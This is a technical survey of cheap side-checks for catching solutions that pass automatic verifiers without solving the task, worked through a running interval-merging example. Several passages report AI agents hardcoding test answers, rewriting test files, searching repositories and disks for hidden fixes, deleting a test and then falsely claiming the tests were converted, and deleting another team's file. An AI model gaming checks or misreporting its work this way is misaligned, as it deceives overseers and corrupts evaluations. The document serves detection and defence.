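# Cheap side-checks for catching solutions that pass a verifier without solving the task

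## Passing a verifier without doing the task

A verifier is a program that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution without human review. The most familiar kind is the test suite, which runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Another kind is the proof checker, such as Lean, which confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, also count programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, and language models that grade other models' responses. A solution's *primary verifier* is the automatic test or score that the solution was built, searched for or trained to satisfy.

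A primary verifier rarely covers everything its author wants it to. A function that takes a list of numbers has endless possible inputs, while a test suite holds perhaps a few dozen. Somebody must also know the right output before a test can compare anything with it. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Its tests are easy to write because anyone can look up that 1900 was not one. For most real programs, nobody knows the answers in advance and working them out by hand takes a lot of work, so testers write only the cases they can settle. Proof checkers have a different gap. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

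A *degenerate solution* passes the primary verifier without solving the task the verifier stands for, whether by cheating or by accident. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how common such solutions are in competitive programming, using programs sampled from two small open models. Of the programs that passed each problem's public tests, about 20 percent were wrong on one benchmark, 25 percent on a second and 65 percent on a third, even though the tests caught between 82 and 91 percent of all wrong programs. On the third benchmark, the figures for the smaller model imply that only about six programs in a hundred were right, and that nearly twice as many wrong programs passed the tests.

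### A function that merges intervals

In the running example, a function takes a list of intervals and must return the non-overlapping intervals that cover the same points, listed from left to right. Intervals that share only an endpoint count as overlapping. NeetCode's *56. Merge Intervals* gives the standard solution, which sorts the intervals by their starts and then goes through them once. One pass is enough because, after sorting, each interval can overlap only the one most recently added to the output.

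Suppose that the primary verifier consists of three *visible tests*, meaning test cases that the solver can read or receives feedback from:

- [1,3],[2,6] gives [1,6]
- [1,4],[4,5] gives [1,5]
- [5,8],[1,6] gives [1,8]

Here are three functions that pass all of them and do not merge intervals.

- Solution A is a lookup table. It holds the three test inputs with their answers and returns an empty list for any other input.
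- Solution B returns one interval, from the smallest endpoint in the input to the largest.
- Solution C takes the intervals in the order in which they arrive, without sorting. It compares each with the last interval in its output, joins the two if they overlap, and otherwise adds the new one at the end.

Two further inputs separate them from a genuine solution.

| Input | Right answer | A | B | C |
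|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2],[5,6] | [1,2],[5,6] | empty list | [1,6] | [1,2],[5,6] |
| [1,3],[6,8],[2,7] | [1,8] | empty list | [1,8] | [1,3],[2,8] |

Every visible test contains exactly two intervals, and the right answer is always a single interval. The tests vary in other ways: one has its intervals out of order, and another settles whether touching intervals merge. A fails on practically any new input. B fails on any list with a gap, and C can fail when a third interval arrives late, but no test includes either case. C is right on every sorted list, and people who make up examples tend to write them sorted. Kavanagh, explaining the same problem, lists the missing sort among the common mistakes.

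*EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build benchmarks, describes a benchmark task that asks for this same function. The task's prompt includes a sample in which (1,3),(2,4),(7,8) becomes (1,4),(7,8). Used as a fourth visible test, that sample would have caught A and B but not C. It would have caught nothing in the benchmark itself, because the verifier's code had no branch for the task and never used the reference answer supplied with it. All ten candidate submissions therefore received the same score of 0.1.

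### Exploits, lucky heuristics and honest errors

Solution A is a deliberate exploit because its code deals only with the tests and has nothing to do with intervals. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents a folder that held both the problem and its test files. It counted hardcoded answers and adversarial edits to the tests as clear cases of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score from a reward or test in a way its designer did not intend. Similar exploits occur in tasks much larger than small puzzles (one agent produced a "compiler" that was a table of memorised test programs) and outside programming. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the listed trains correctly, so several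 models passed by writing out each train's label instead of giving a rule.

The word "deliberate" describes the solution's form and need not imply intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computing, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by random variation and selection, on a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no elements out of order.

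Solution B is a heuristic that happens to pass. It processes its input and, on some inputs, gives the right answer for roughly the right reason. Gabor and colleagues describe programs that search exhaustively on small inputs and return a fixed value, such as 0, on large ones, because 0 is usually correct there. Anthropic's Claude Code, running a model since superseded, submitted heuristics on 30 of 145 problems. Twenty-four of these failed at least one visible test, leaving six that were degenerate in the sense used here. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case that is closer to a real solution, in which agents built a database with a separate handler for each query feature. Each handler passed its own tests, but the handlers had no shared record of tables and columns, so queries that combined the features failed.

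Other wrong solutions, like solution C, are honest errors. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes one from a task that involved performing a series of operations on two arrays, A and B. One operation copies B into A. The faulty program used `A = B`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, instead of `A = B[:]`, which makes a copy. The mistake shows only if a test copies, then updates one array, then queries the other. None of the 16 selected tests included that sequence, but four of the eight ground-truth tests caught the error.

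Zhao and colleagues inspected the systems that their agents generated and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more of the failures came from features that did not work together and from unhandled edge cases. Checks designed to catch cheating may therefore target the least common problem, and also the easiest to detect, since a pure lookup table fails on almost any new input. Gabor and colleagues observe that agents often mix a general algorithm with hardcoded cases, which is harder to detect. An honest error can also be hard to detect, since it may appear only after a particular chain of events.

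### Cheap checks and their two kinds of error

A *side-check* is a further test, separate from the primary verifier, that a genuine solution should pass and a degenerate one may fail. It takes little effort mainly because nobody has to supply the full right answer. It should also take little computation, so that it can be run on every candidate, and little of an expert's time to write. In Mughal and Bilal's leap-year example, one such check requires any year the function reports as a leap year to be divisible by 4. This check takes one line of code and no calendar, but it passes a function that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year.

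For the interval task, an obvious side-check is that no two intervals in the output may overlap. On the input [1,3],[6,8],[2,7] this catches C, whose output contains both [1,3] and [2,8]. It never catches B, because a single interval has nothing to overlap with. Nor does it catch A, whose empty list passes for the same reason that GenProg's did. Each of these is a *false accept*: a wrong or degenerate solution that a check lets through. The opposite mistake, a *false reject*, is a genuine solution that a check turns away. Someone who studied only the three visible tests might propose that the output must always contain fewer intervals than the input. All three tests agree with this, and it would reject a correct function on [1,2],[5,6]. (Much of the literature calls the two errors false positives and false negatives.)

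Xu and colleagues point out that checks of this kind test necessary conditions. If the condition really is necessary, a failure proves the solution wrong, while a pass shows only that this check found nothing. A pass is much stronger evidence for some checks than for others. In their measurements, simple format and domain constraints on logic puzzles caught between 35 and 56 percent of wrong answers. A language model that looked for errors in its own solutions to olympiad mathematics caught 9 to 13 percent, and a few percent of the answers it rejected were correct.

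False rejects lose good work, and they can also encourage cheating, because a verifier that rejects valid solutions leaves hardly any honest way to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 54 to 95 percent of correct answers written in a different form. Nine of the problems that Gabor and colleagues used had tests that accepted only one arbitrary output among several valid ones or contradicted the problem's own rules. OpenAI's agent Codex hardcoded the answers on four of those nine problems, but on only one of the other 145.

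### What puts a verifier under pressure

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a verifier's judgments. The model produces a group of responses to each problem, and the verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. In the most common version, the training algorithm then makes responses that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models and calls the verifier exact in mathematics and code. The figures of Xu and colleagues make that hard to accept, at least for code. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show what happens when the verifier is not exact. In the simple case where it accepts every correct response, the average reward is $p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response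 and $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Training raises this sum regardless of how it is split between the two terms, so reward can rise while correctness falls.

Best-of-many search leaves the model as it is, draws many candidate solutions, and submits one that the verifier accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives its chance of success on a given problem. Let $p$ be the probability that a single candidate is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the search picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of submitting a correct solution after $N$ draws is

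$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success levels off at $a/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose the model solves a problem one time in twenty, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and one in twenty wrong ones. Then success cannot exceed about 51 percent, however many candidates the model generates.

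*Optimisation pressure* is how hard, and over how many attempts, a process like these pushes towards a pass. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to test suites. Repeated sampling alone can produce part of the effect. As *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains, easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and a pass on one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern from human re-marking, with passes more often being errors when they took more samples to get. A search that learns from its own scores can also find and exploit weaknesses in the verifier. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly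 varies the best-scoring programs so far. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited, for example, verifiers that used a discrete approximation to check a global condition, such as a function being positive.

More feedback from the same verifier does not help reveal which accepted responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the training records are identical, and no monitor that reads only those records can distinguish the two situations. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness, which works in their experiments but requires someone who can determine whether a response is correct. Side-checks are an inexpensive substitute for these audits. It is uncertain whether and when developers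 can rely on them, because a side-check whose verdict feeds back into the search or the training may become another target, with false accepts of its own. For example, solution B passes the no-overlap check although nobody designed it to, so rewarding a search for passing that check would not steer it away from B.

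## Finding where the main verifier can be fooled before adding checks

A side-check is worth adding only if it catches wrong answers that the main verifier accepts, so the first step is to find out which ones it accepts and on which tasks. This need not take much work, because a model or a short program can generate wrong answers to run through the verifier.

### Types of failure

Most false accepts belong to one of six types, although a single solution may combine several. In the interval task they could look like this:

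| Type | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised cases | A table of the visible inputs with their answers | Almost any new input |
| Special-casing | A merge that mishandles unsorted lists, plus a branch for the one unsorted visible input | Another unsorted list |
| Trivial or empty answer | An empty list, given to a verifier that looks only for overlaps | Checking that the output covers the input's points |
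| Feature that works only in isolation | A merge that reorders the caller's own list, which breaks the next function to use it | A test that runs both functions |
| Tolerance exploit | [10001,20000] in place of [10000,20000], where the verifier allows an error of 0.01 percent | An exact comparison |
| Interference with the scorer | Code that rewrites the test file | Nothing in the output |

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found real examples of all six in tests that developers use to train or rank AI agents. One attack replaced a query rewriter with a 16-entry table of the queries in the tests. A security option that should have blocked untrusted arguments blocked only the two that the tests tried. One grader of scientific results checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced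 the locations of the optima with "not a number". Another accepted a map with every value multiplied by 1.34. A codec kept its index in memory, so it could decode only what the same process had encoded. A Lean proof passed after a custom proof command switched off the type check in Lean's kernel, the part of the checker that everything else relies on.

Some exploits are hard to classify. One patch in a public training set recognised the tests' random seeds and returned answers from its own table. The code looks like computation however it is read, but running the tests with a new seed immediately exposes the exploit.

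### What only isolation can stop

Extra tests of the output can't catch code that interferes with the scorer, because the verdict no longer depends on the output. For example, if the submitted code makes every comparison return true, any added tests that compare outputs will pass too.

Copied answers pass the verifier because they are correct. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves an evaluation task using information the designers didn't intend it to have. This may not matter to someone who only wants a bug fixed, but training on copied answers rewards copying, and counting them in an evaluation gives a wrong measure of ability.

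The remedy in both cases is to keep the scorer and the answer out of the agent's reach. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which revises a benchmark of repair tasks in real software repositories, does this with three changes. The verifier now reverts any changes to test files before applying its own tests, whereas the earlier version only told agents not to edit them. The maintainers erased the repository history from which an agent could recover the fix. They also cut off network access while the agent works, because a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

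Isolation makes such attempts fail, but models still make them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover it anyway. The models searched the repository's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's data files, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the models' continued searching does not by itself show where they learned it.

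### How often current models cheat

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures cover more than fooled verifiers, because cheating here also includes crossing a boundary, as when an agent clearing space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team still needed.

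Cheating rates also depend heavily on circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents built from six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. The rate is lower in everyday use, where *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted an integration test it could not convert, then said it had converted the tests.

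All these counts depend on somebody or something recognising a cheat. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its own cheating rates lower bounds because the model that reads its transcripts may miss cases. How much such a reader can miss is the subject of TRACE, a benchmark that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built from 517 agent transcripts, 249 of them honest. It sorts 54 kinds of hack into ten categories under four headings:

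- exploiting the test suite, for instance by editing tests or targeting particular cases
- degrading the solution, for instance by hardcoding values or padding code with comments to please a grader of style
- exploiting the context, through leaked information or misused tools
- manipulating the execution environment, for instance by changing a timeout where the user asked for faster code

About 39 percent of the transcripts contain more than one kind of hack. A model wrote the transcripts on request, so these proportions are weak evidence of how common each kind is in practice. GPT-5.2, the best detector available in January 2026, scored 63 percent on a measure that combines missed hacks with false alarms, and 45 percent when it saw each transcript alone. Newer models may do better. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the difficulty of detecting hacks from transcripts by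 planting known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one.

### Sampling from the untrained model

Published rates describe models, but a developer needs to know where one particular verifier can be fooled. The simplest audit uses the model that is about to be trained. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) ran this four-step audit on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each.

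1. Before any training, draw a fixed number of solutions to each task from the model. Zhang drew 16.
2. Run every solution on the primary verifier.
3. Run every solution on a stronger suite. MBPP+, a later extension, supplies about 105 automatically generated tests per task.
4. Compute each task's leakiness, the share of the accepted solutions that the stronger suite rejects:

$$L = \frac{\text{solutions that pass the primary verifier and fail the stronger suite}}{\text{solutions that pass the primary verifier}}$$

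If 12 of 16 solutions to the interval task pass the three visible tests, and three of those 12 omit the sort like solution C, the leakiness is 0.25. The tests for the tasks at the top of the ranking need attention.

Leakiness estimates are least reliable on hard tasks because few solutions pass. If four solutions are accepted and none is a false accept, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.60. Solutions generated later, during training, exposed leaks on 74 tasks that had been marked clean in the audit.

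The stronger suite can also reject correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of repository repairs, and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them reject correct work. Each verdict required a model to write a patch that followed the task statement but failed the tests. Two families of models agreed on 963 of the cases. A leakiness score therefore mixes false accepts by the main verifier with false rejects by the stronger suite, and somebody has to read a few of the disputed programs to estimate the proportions.

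### Attacking a suite that has only a reference fix

Repository tasks rarely come with a second test suite, but they do come with the fix that the project's developers made, which Rajan uses as a reference instead. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used repair benchmark, aiming to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference on 6 to 12 further inputs. On 11 tasks (22.4 percent), a passing patch behaved differently from the reference. The figure rose to 57.8 percent when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches under the same instructions. The tests had not changed, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the suite.

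The comparison with the reference matters because an intended exploit can turn out to be the genuine fix. When Rajan hid the reference from the stronger attacker, this happened with 28 of its 91 passing "exploits". For a small bug, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to repair it. A patch can also behave differently from the reference and still be correct, since two good fixes can differ on inputs that the issue never mentions. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue states lowers the 57.8 percent to 21.8 percent.

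An attack shows which wrong patches could pass a test suite. To find wrong patches that had actually passed, Rajan examined 5,016 recorded agent runs that researchers had used to train an open coding model. Each run had been kept because its patch passed the tests. Of 873 patches that were not identical to the reference, 169 gave a different answer from it on a case described in the issue. A reviewing model classified 60 of these, or 6.9 percent of the 873, as wrong fixes. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in ordering or formatting. Further model reviews put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4 and 10.5 percent, but no person labelled any case. The shares in two other training sets were 5.4 and 2.3 percent. The probes for the first set cost $45.88, very little compared with a training run.

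Careful repair makes a verifier harder to fool but doesn't remove every weakness. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, and a single round of attacks still fooled the verifier on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. Models competing for a score exploit far fewer weaknesses than a deliberate attacker finds. On DeepSWE, another recent benchmark, the same audit confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models.

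### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see how it misbehaves. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers, in five stages:

1. Write down some tasks with their right answers.
2. Generate wrong or oddly formatted responses by fixed kinds of alteration, such as stating two contradictory answers or printing the expected text instead of returning it.
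3. Give each response to the verifier under test and to a stricter version of it.
4. Record both verdicts.
5. Study the cases that the first accepts and the second rejects.

Ray tried this on deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, calls to software tools and short programs, then repaired them one check at a time. The arithmetic verifier took the first number in a response as the answer, and passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Rejecting contradictory answers removed none of the 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For programs, refusing to count printed text cut the false accepts from 55 in 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. Developers can use an experiment like this to decide which checks to add. The final zeros are less informative, because Ray planted the faults and also wrote the strict versions.

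Existing software is a fairer test. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text but not as the final answer. Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 percent of all the responses, while math-verify could read 90 percent. A false-accept rate of zero is worthless if the verifier can't parse its input. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it failed to parse any of them.

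Ray also ran a simple search against the faulty arithmetic verifier, guided only by the reward. The search reached an average reward of 0.967, but the strict version of the verifier accepted only 15 percent of its answers. Because the search drew on a fixed pool of response templates, many of them exploits, the result is stronger evidence of how readily feedback amplifies a known fault than of how long a model would take to discover a new one.

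### Answers made right or wrong by construction

Fuzzing needs a second verifier to act as judge. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by building test answers that are known to be right or wrong from how they were made. Xin starts with a known right answer $g$ and applies an alteration $T$ that cannot change its mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying out a fraction. The result $T(g)$ is still right, so a verifier that rejects it has made a false reject. Other alterations, such as adding 1, must change the meaning, and a verifier that accepts the result has made a false accept. Testing four verifiers with 4,990 answers and 43 alterations produced 307,420 verdicts on ordinary processors.

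A verifier's failures count only on the kinds of input it is meant to handle, so failing to extract a boxed answer doesn't count against a verifier that isn't meant to extract one. A crash or timeout counts as no verdict, because otherwise a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all.

Gupta and Joshi's range of 54 to 95 percent for the acceptance of correct answers comes from this audit. The cause was mostly trivial: in the default LaTeX setting of math-verify, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the false rejects. The most instructive false accept came from another checker, a reference design built on the algebra library SymPy. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so that it accepted an answer $a$ whenever

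$$|a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

For an answer that is too large by exactly 1, the left side equals 1, and the condition holds whenever $|g|$ is at least 10,000. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from there upwards. Its 16 percent false-accept rate on these answers is therefore just the share of sampled answers that were that large. A developer who saw only the average might dismiss it as noise, but the fault is certain to appear on problems with large whole-number answers.

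The method also works for graders of numerical results. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 known ways, by scaling, shuffling, truncating or adding noise. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. A model attacking the graders directly had broken none of these five, so both tests are worth running.

### Does a leaky suite damage training?

An audit finds false accepts but doesn't show whether training on them makes a model worse. Zhang tested this by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks under two different rewards. The leaky arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the hardened arm rewarded programs that passed the MBPP+ tests instead. Each arm had five runs of 400 training steps with different random seeds, and everything else was identical. Zhang then evaluated the trained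 models from both arms on 292 held-out tasks, using extra tests of the MBPP+ kind. The main comparisons were preregistered, with their thresholds fixed before the data existed.

The audit of the untrained model predicted well on which tasks the reward would often go to incorrect programs. Across tasks, the Spearman rank correlation between leakiness before training and the share of rewarded programs that were false accepts during training was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

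In an exploratory part of the study, Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false accepts under written rules and could confirm 47.57 percent as faulty code, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. Many of the rest failed because an extra test was mistaken, used an input the task did not allow, or ran out of time. The first version of the rules had given 68.84 percent, and the share fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

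The two arms performed almost equally on the unseen tasks. The hardened arm finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5. On the training tasks, the leaky arm collected 8.37 points more reward, so the leak had inflated the score without visibly changing what the model could do.

One reason is that training compares each program's reward with its group's average. If a group of eight has three correct programs, two false accepts and three failures, the average reward is 5/8, so each accepted program gets the same advantage of +3/8, whether or not it is correct. All the reinforcement goes to wrong code only when every accepted program in a group is a false accept, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups in which anything passed. The wrong programs also looked like ordinary mistakes. Fresh samples from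 untrained models contained the same wrong outputs in 9 of the 11 most persistent cases, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found none. This evidence suggests that training preserved errors the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones.

The result comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for a few hundred steps on short exercises, and there are good reasons not to generalize it further. Models this small may find exploits only by chance, whereas the agents in Gui's experiments searched version-control files for the answer. Exercises of a few lines also leave little room for features that fail only in combination, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden results widens as programs grow. Longer training alone did not multiply the false accepts in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them the test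 would have missed a four-point rise more than half the time. Five seeds are also too few to reliably detect a difference of less than 1.5 points, so a modest loss remains possible. The errors in this suite also happened to be fairly harmless. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues deliberately planted consistent false accepts. Training sometimes collapsed in those experiments, and the outcome depended more on which wrong answers the verifier accepted than on how many.

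## Holding back test cases

In the simplest side-check, a developer sets aside some of the existing test cases before the work starts and runs them only on the finished solution. The solver never sees these *held-out cases* or gets feedback from them. Solution A, the lookup table for the interval task, fails almost any held-out case.

Researchers in automated program repair began holding back test cases early, because a repair tool searches for any patch that passes the tests it is given. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) reports results for four such tools. Depending on the tool, only 13.8 to 41.6 percent of the patches passed every test in an independent suite.

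The rule against giving the solver feedback on held-out cases is strict. A developer who tells the solver how many of these cases it failed, and then asks for another attempt, has started to turn them into visible tests.

### How many cases

Let $f$ be the share of inputs on which a solution fails. A case drawn at random from those inputs exposes the fault with probability $f$ and misses it with probability $1-f$. If the developer draws $n$ cases independently, the solution survives only when all of them miss, so its chance of survival is

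$$(1-f)^n.$$

A solution that fails on 5 percent of inputs passes all ten held-out cases with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. Reducing that probability below 5 percent requires at least 59 cases, since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95 \approx 58.4$.

| Share of inputs on which the solution fails | Chance of surviving 10 cases | Cases needed for survival below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
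| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

For small $f$, the last column is roughly $3/f$. Ten held-out cases are enough to catch a lookup table, but they will usually miss a program that fails on one input in a hundred.

Developers rarely know $f$, but they can use the formula to work out which failure rates a clean pass makes unlikely. With ten cases, a solution that fails on 26 percent of inputs passes them all about one time in twenty, so a clean pass is good evidence only against failure rates above 26 percent.

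Searches that produce many candidates need more test cases. If 20 wrong candidates each fail on 5 percent of inputs, about one will, on average, pass all of 59 cases. It takes 117 cases to get down to a 5 percent chance that any of the 20 passes.

### The source matters more than the number

The formula assumes that the held-out cases are drawn from the inputs the developer cares about. Suppose whoever wrote the three visible interval tests writes fifty more in the same style, each with two intervals that overlap or touch. Solution B, which returns one interval from the smallest endpoint to the largest, is right on all of them. Its failure share on such cases is zero, so it would pass any number of them, even though it is wrong on every list with a gap.

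Randomly generated cases help, but longer lists can be a much weaker test, even though they look more thorough. Two intervals with endpoints picked at random from a wide range leave a gap between them a third of the time, so B passes ten such cases less than 2 percent of the time. With fifty intervals picked the same way, some long interval covers nearly every gap. B then fails on only about 2 percent of lists and passes all ten in a set of ten about four times in five.

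He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured how much the source matters in competitive programming. They state that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong. They then had a language model build new suites in layers:

1. The model writes ten small inputs that imitate the examples in the problem statement.
2. The model writes a program that produces random inputs across the permitted range. Where the answer is a category such as yes or no, it writes one generator per category, so that the cases don't all have the same answer.
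3. The model describes several flawed solutions, works out where each would fail or run too slowly, and writes generators for those situations.

To grade the suites, He and colleagues ran them on programs whose true verdict they could get from official tests or the competition website. They report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, which is the same as the ceiling $a/s$ on best-of-many search. The figures below are for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model.

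| Cases in the suite | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average over four difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitations of the examples | 88% | 8% | 42% |
| The same, plus generated random inputs | 95% | 48% | 65% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 95% | 56% | 79% |

On the hardest problems, 92% of the programs that passed the imitation tests were wrong, partly because the model solved few of those problems, leaving few correct programs to accept. With programs by the stronger GPT-4o, the same tests reached 47%. The figure therefore depends on both the test suite and the solver, as Rajan's attack rates do. The added layers lowered the share of correct programs accepted by less than two percentage points.

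One of their examples shows why random inputs aren't enough. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up, along a row of squares of different heights. An inefficient program tries every starting square and walks from each. On random heights every walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly and passes. It exceeds the time limit on a row that descends steadily, where every walk runs to the end, but only the third layer of tests contained such a row.

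He and colleagues also deleted cases at random to see how much each suite's precision depended on its size. Removing 60 percent of the official competition tests lowered precision by 0.63 points, while removing 60 percent of their own tests, which average 39 per problem, lowered it by 5.94 points. Many of the official cases evidently repeat one another. A developer with fifty cases of one kind gains more from adding five of another kind than from adding fifty more of the same. Test counts, such as MBPP's three per exercise against about 105 in the suite Zhang used to check them, are informative only if the reader also knows where the cases came from.

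For the interval task, the third layer means writing down B and C and working out which inputs break them. This gives two generators, one for lists with gaps and one for unsorted lists in which a late interval bridges two earlier ones. Wrong solutions that an audit has already found can be used the same way.

### Getting the right answers

The main expense is getting a correct answer for each held-out case. He et al. ran up to eight human-written solutions on every input and accepted the answers when two solutions agreed on more than 90 percent of inputs. Generating the cases cost about 23 cents per problem in model fees, and checking one program took about five seconds on an ordinary processor.

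When no trusted solution exists, a slow one can often supply the test answers. A model that can't write an efficient program can usually write one that tries every possibility, which gives reliable answers on small inputs. In the interval task with small whole-number endpoints, such a program could mark every half-unit that the input covers and read off the unbroken runs. He et al. tested this approach on 165 problems, adding one input of maximum size that a program passed if it finished in time. These suites accepted 17.7 percent of wrong programs, compared with 32.5 percent for suites in which a model wrote the inputs and answers together. The second rate was higher partly because the model kept to tiny cases whose answers it could work out.

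### Held-out cases that reject good work

A held-out case may enforce a requirement the task didn't state. Visible tests can do this too, but a solver can read them to see which convention they require. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* lists as faults both tests that accept only one way of implementing a feature and prompts that omit a requirement the hidden tests enforce. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro V2, are broken by these faults, by tests that check too little, or by misleading prompts.

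Test suites often reject correct programs because they compare outputs character by character. One problem in He and colleagues' collection requires $T/X$ to within a thousandth, and an older suite rejected a correct program because the program printed more decimal places than the stored answer. About a quarter of their problems needed a custom comparison. The interval task avoids this difficulty only because its statement fixes the order of the output.

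The remedy may be to change the task statement and leave the tests alone. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found such faults in nearly half of the SWE-Gym tasks it examined. It adds a block of requirements to the statement to supply the missing information without giving away the solution. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded, where success meant that two models found no leak in the new text and the task then passed a fresh audit.

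### A random split: EvilGenie

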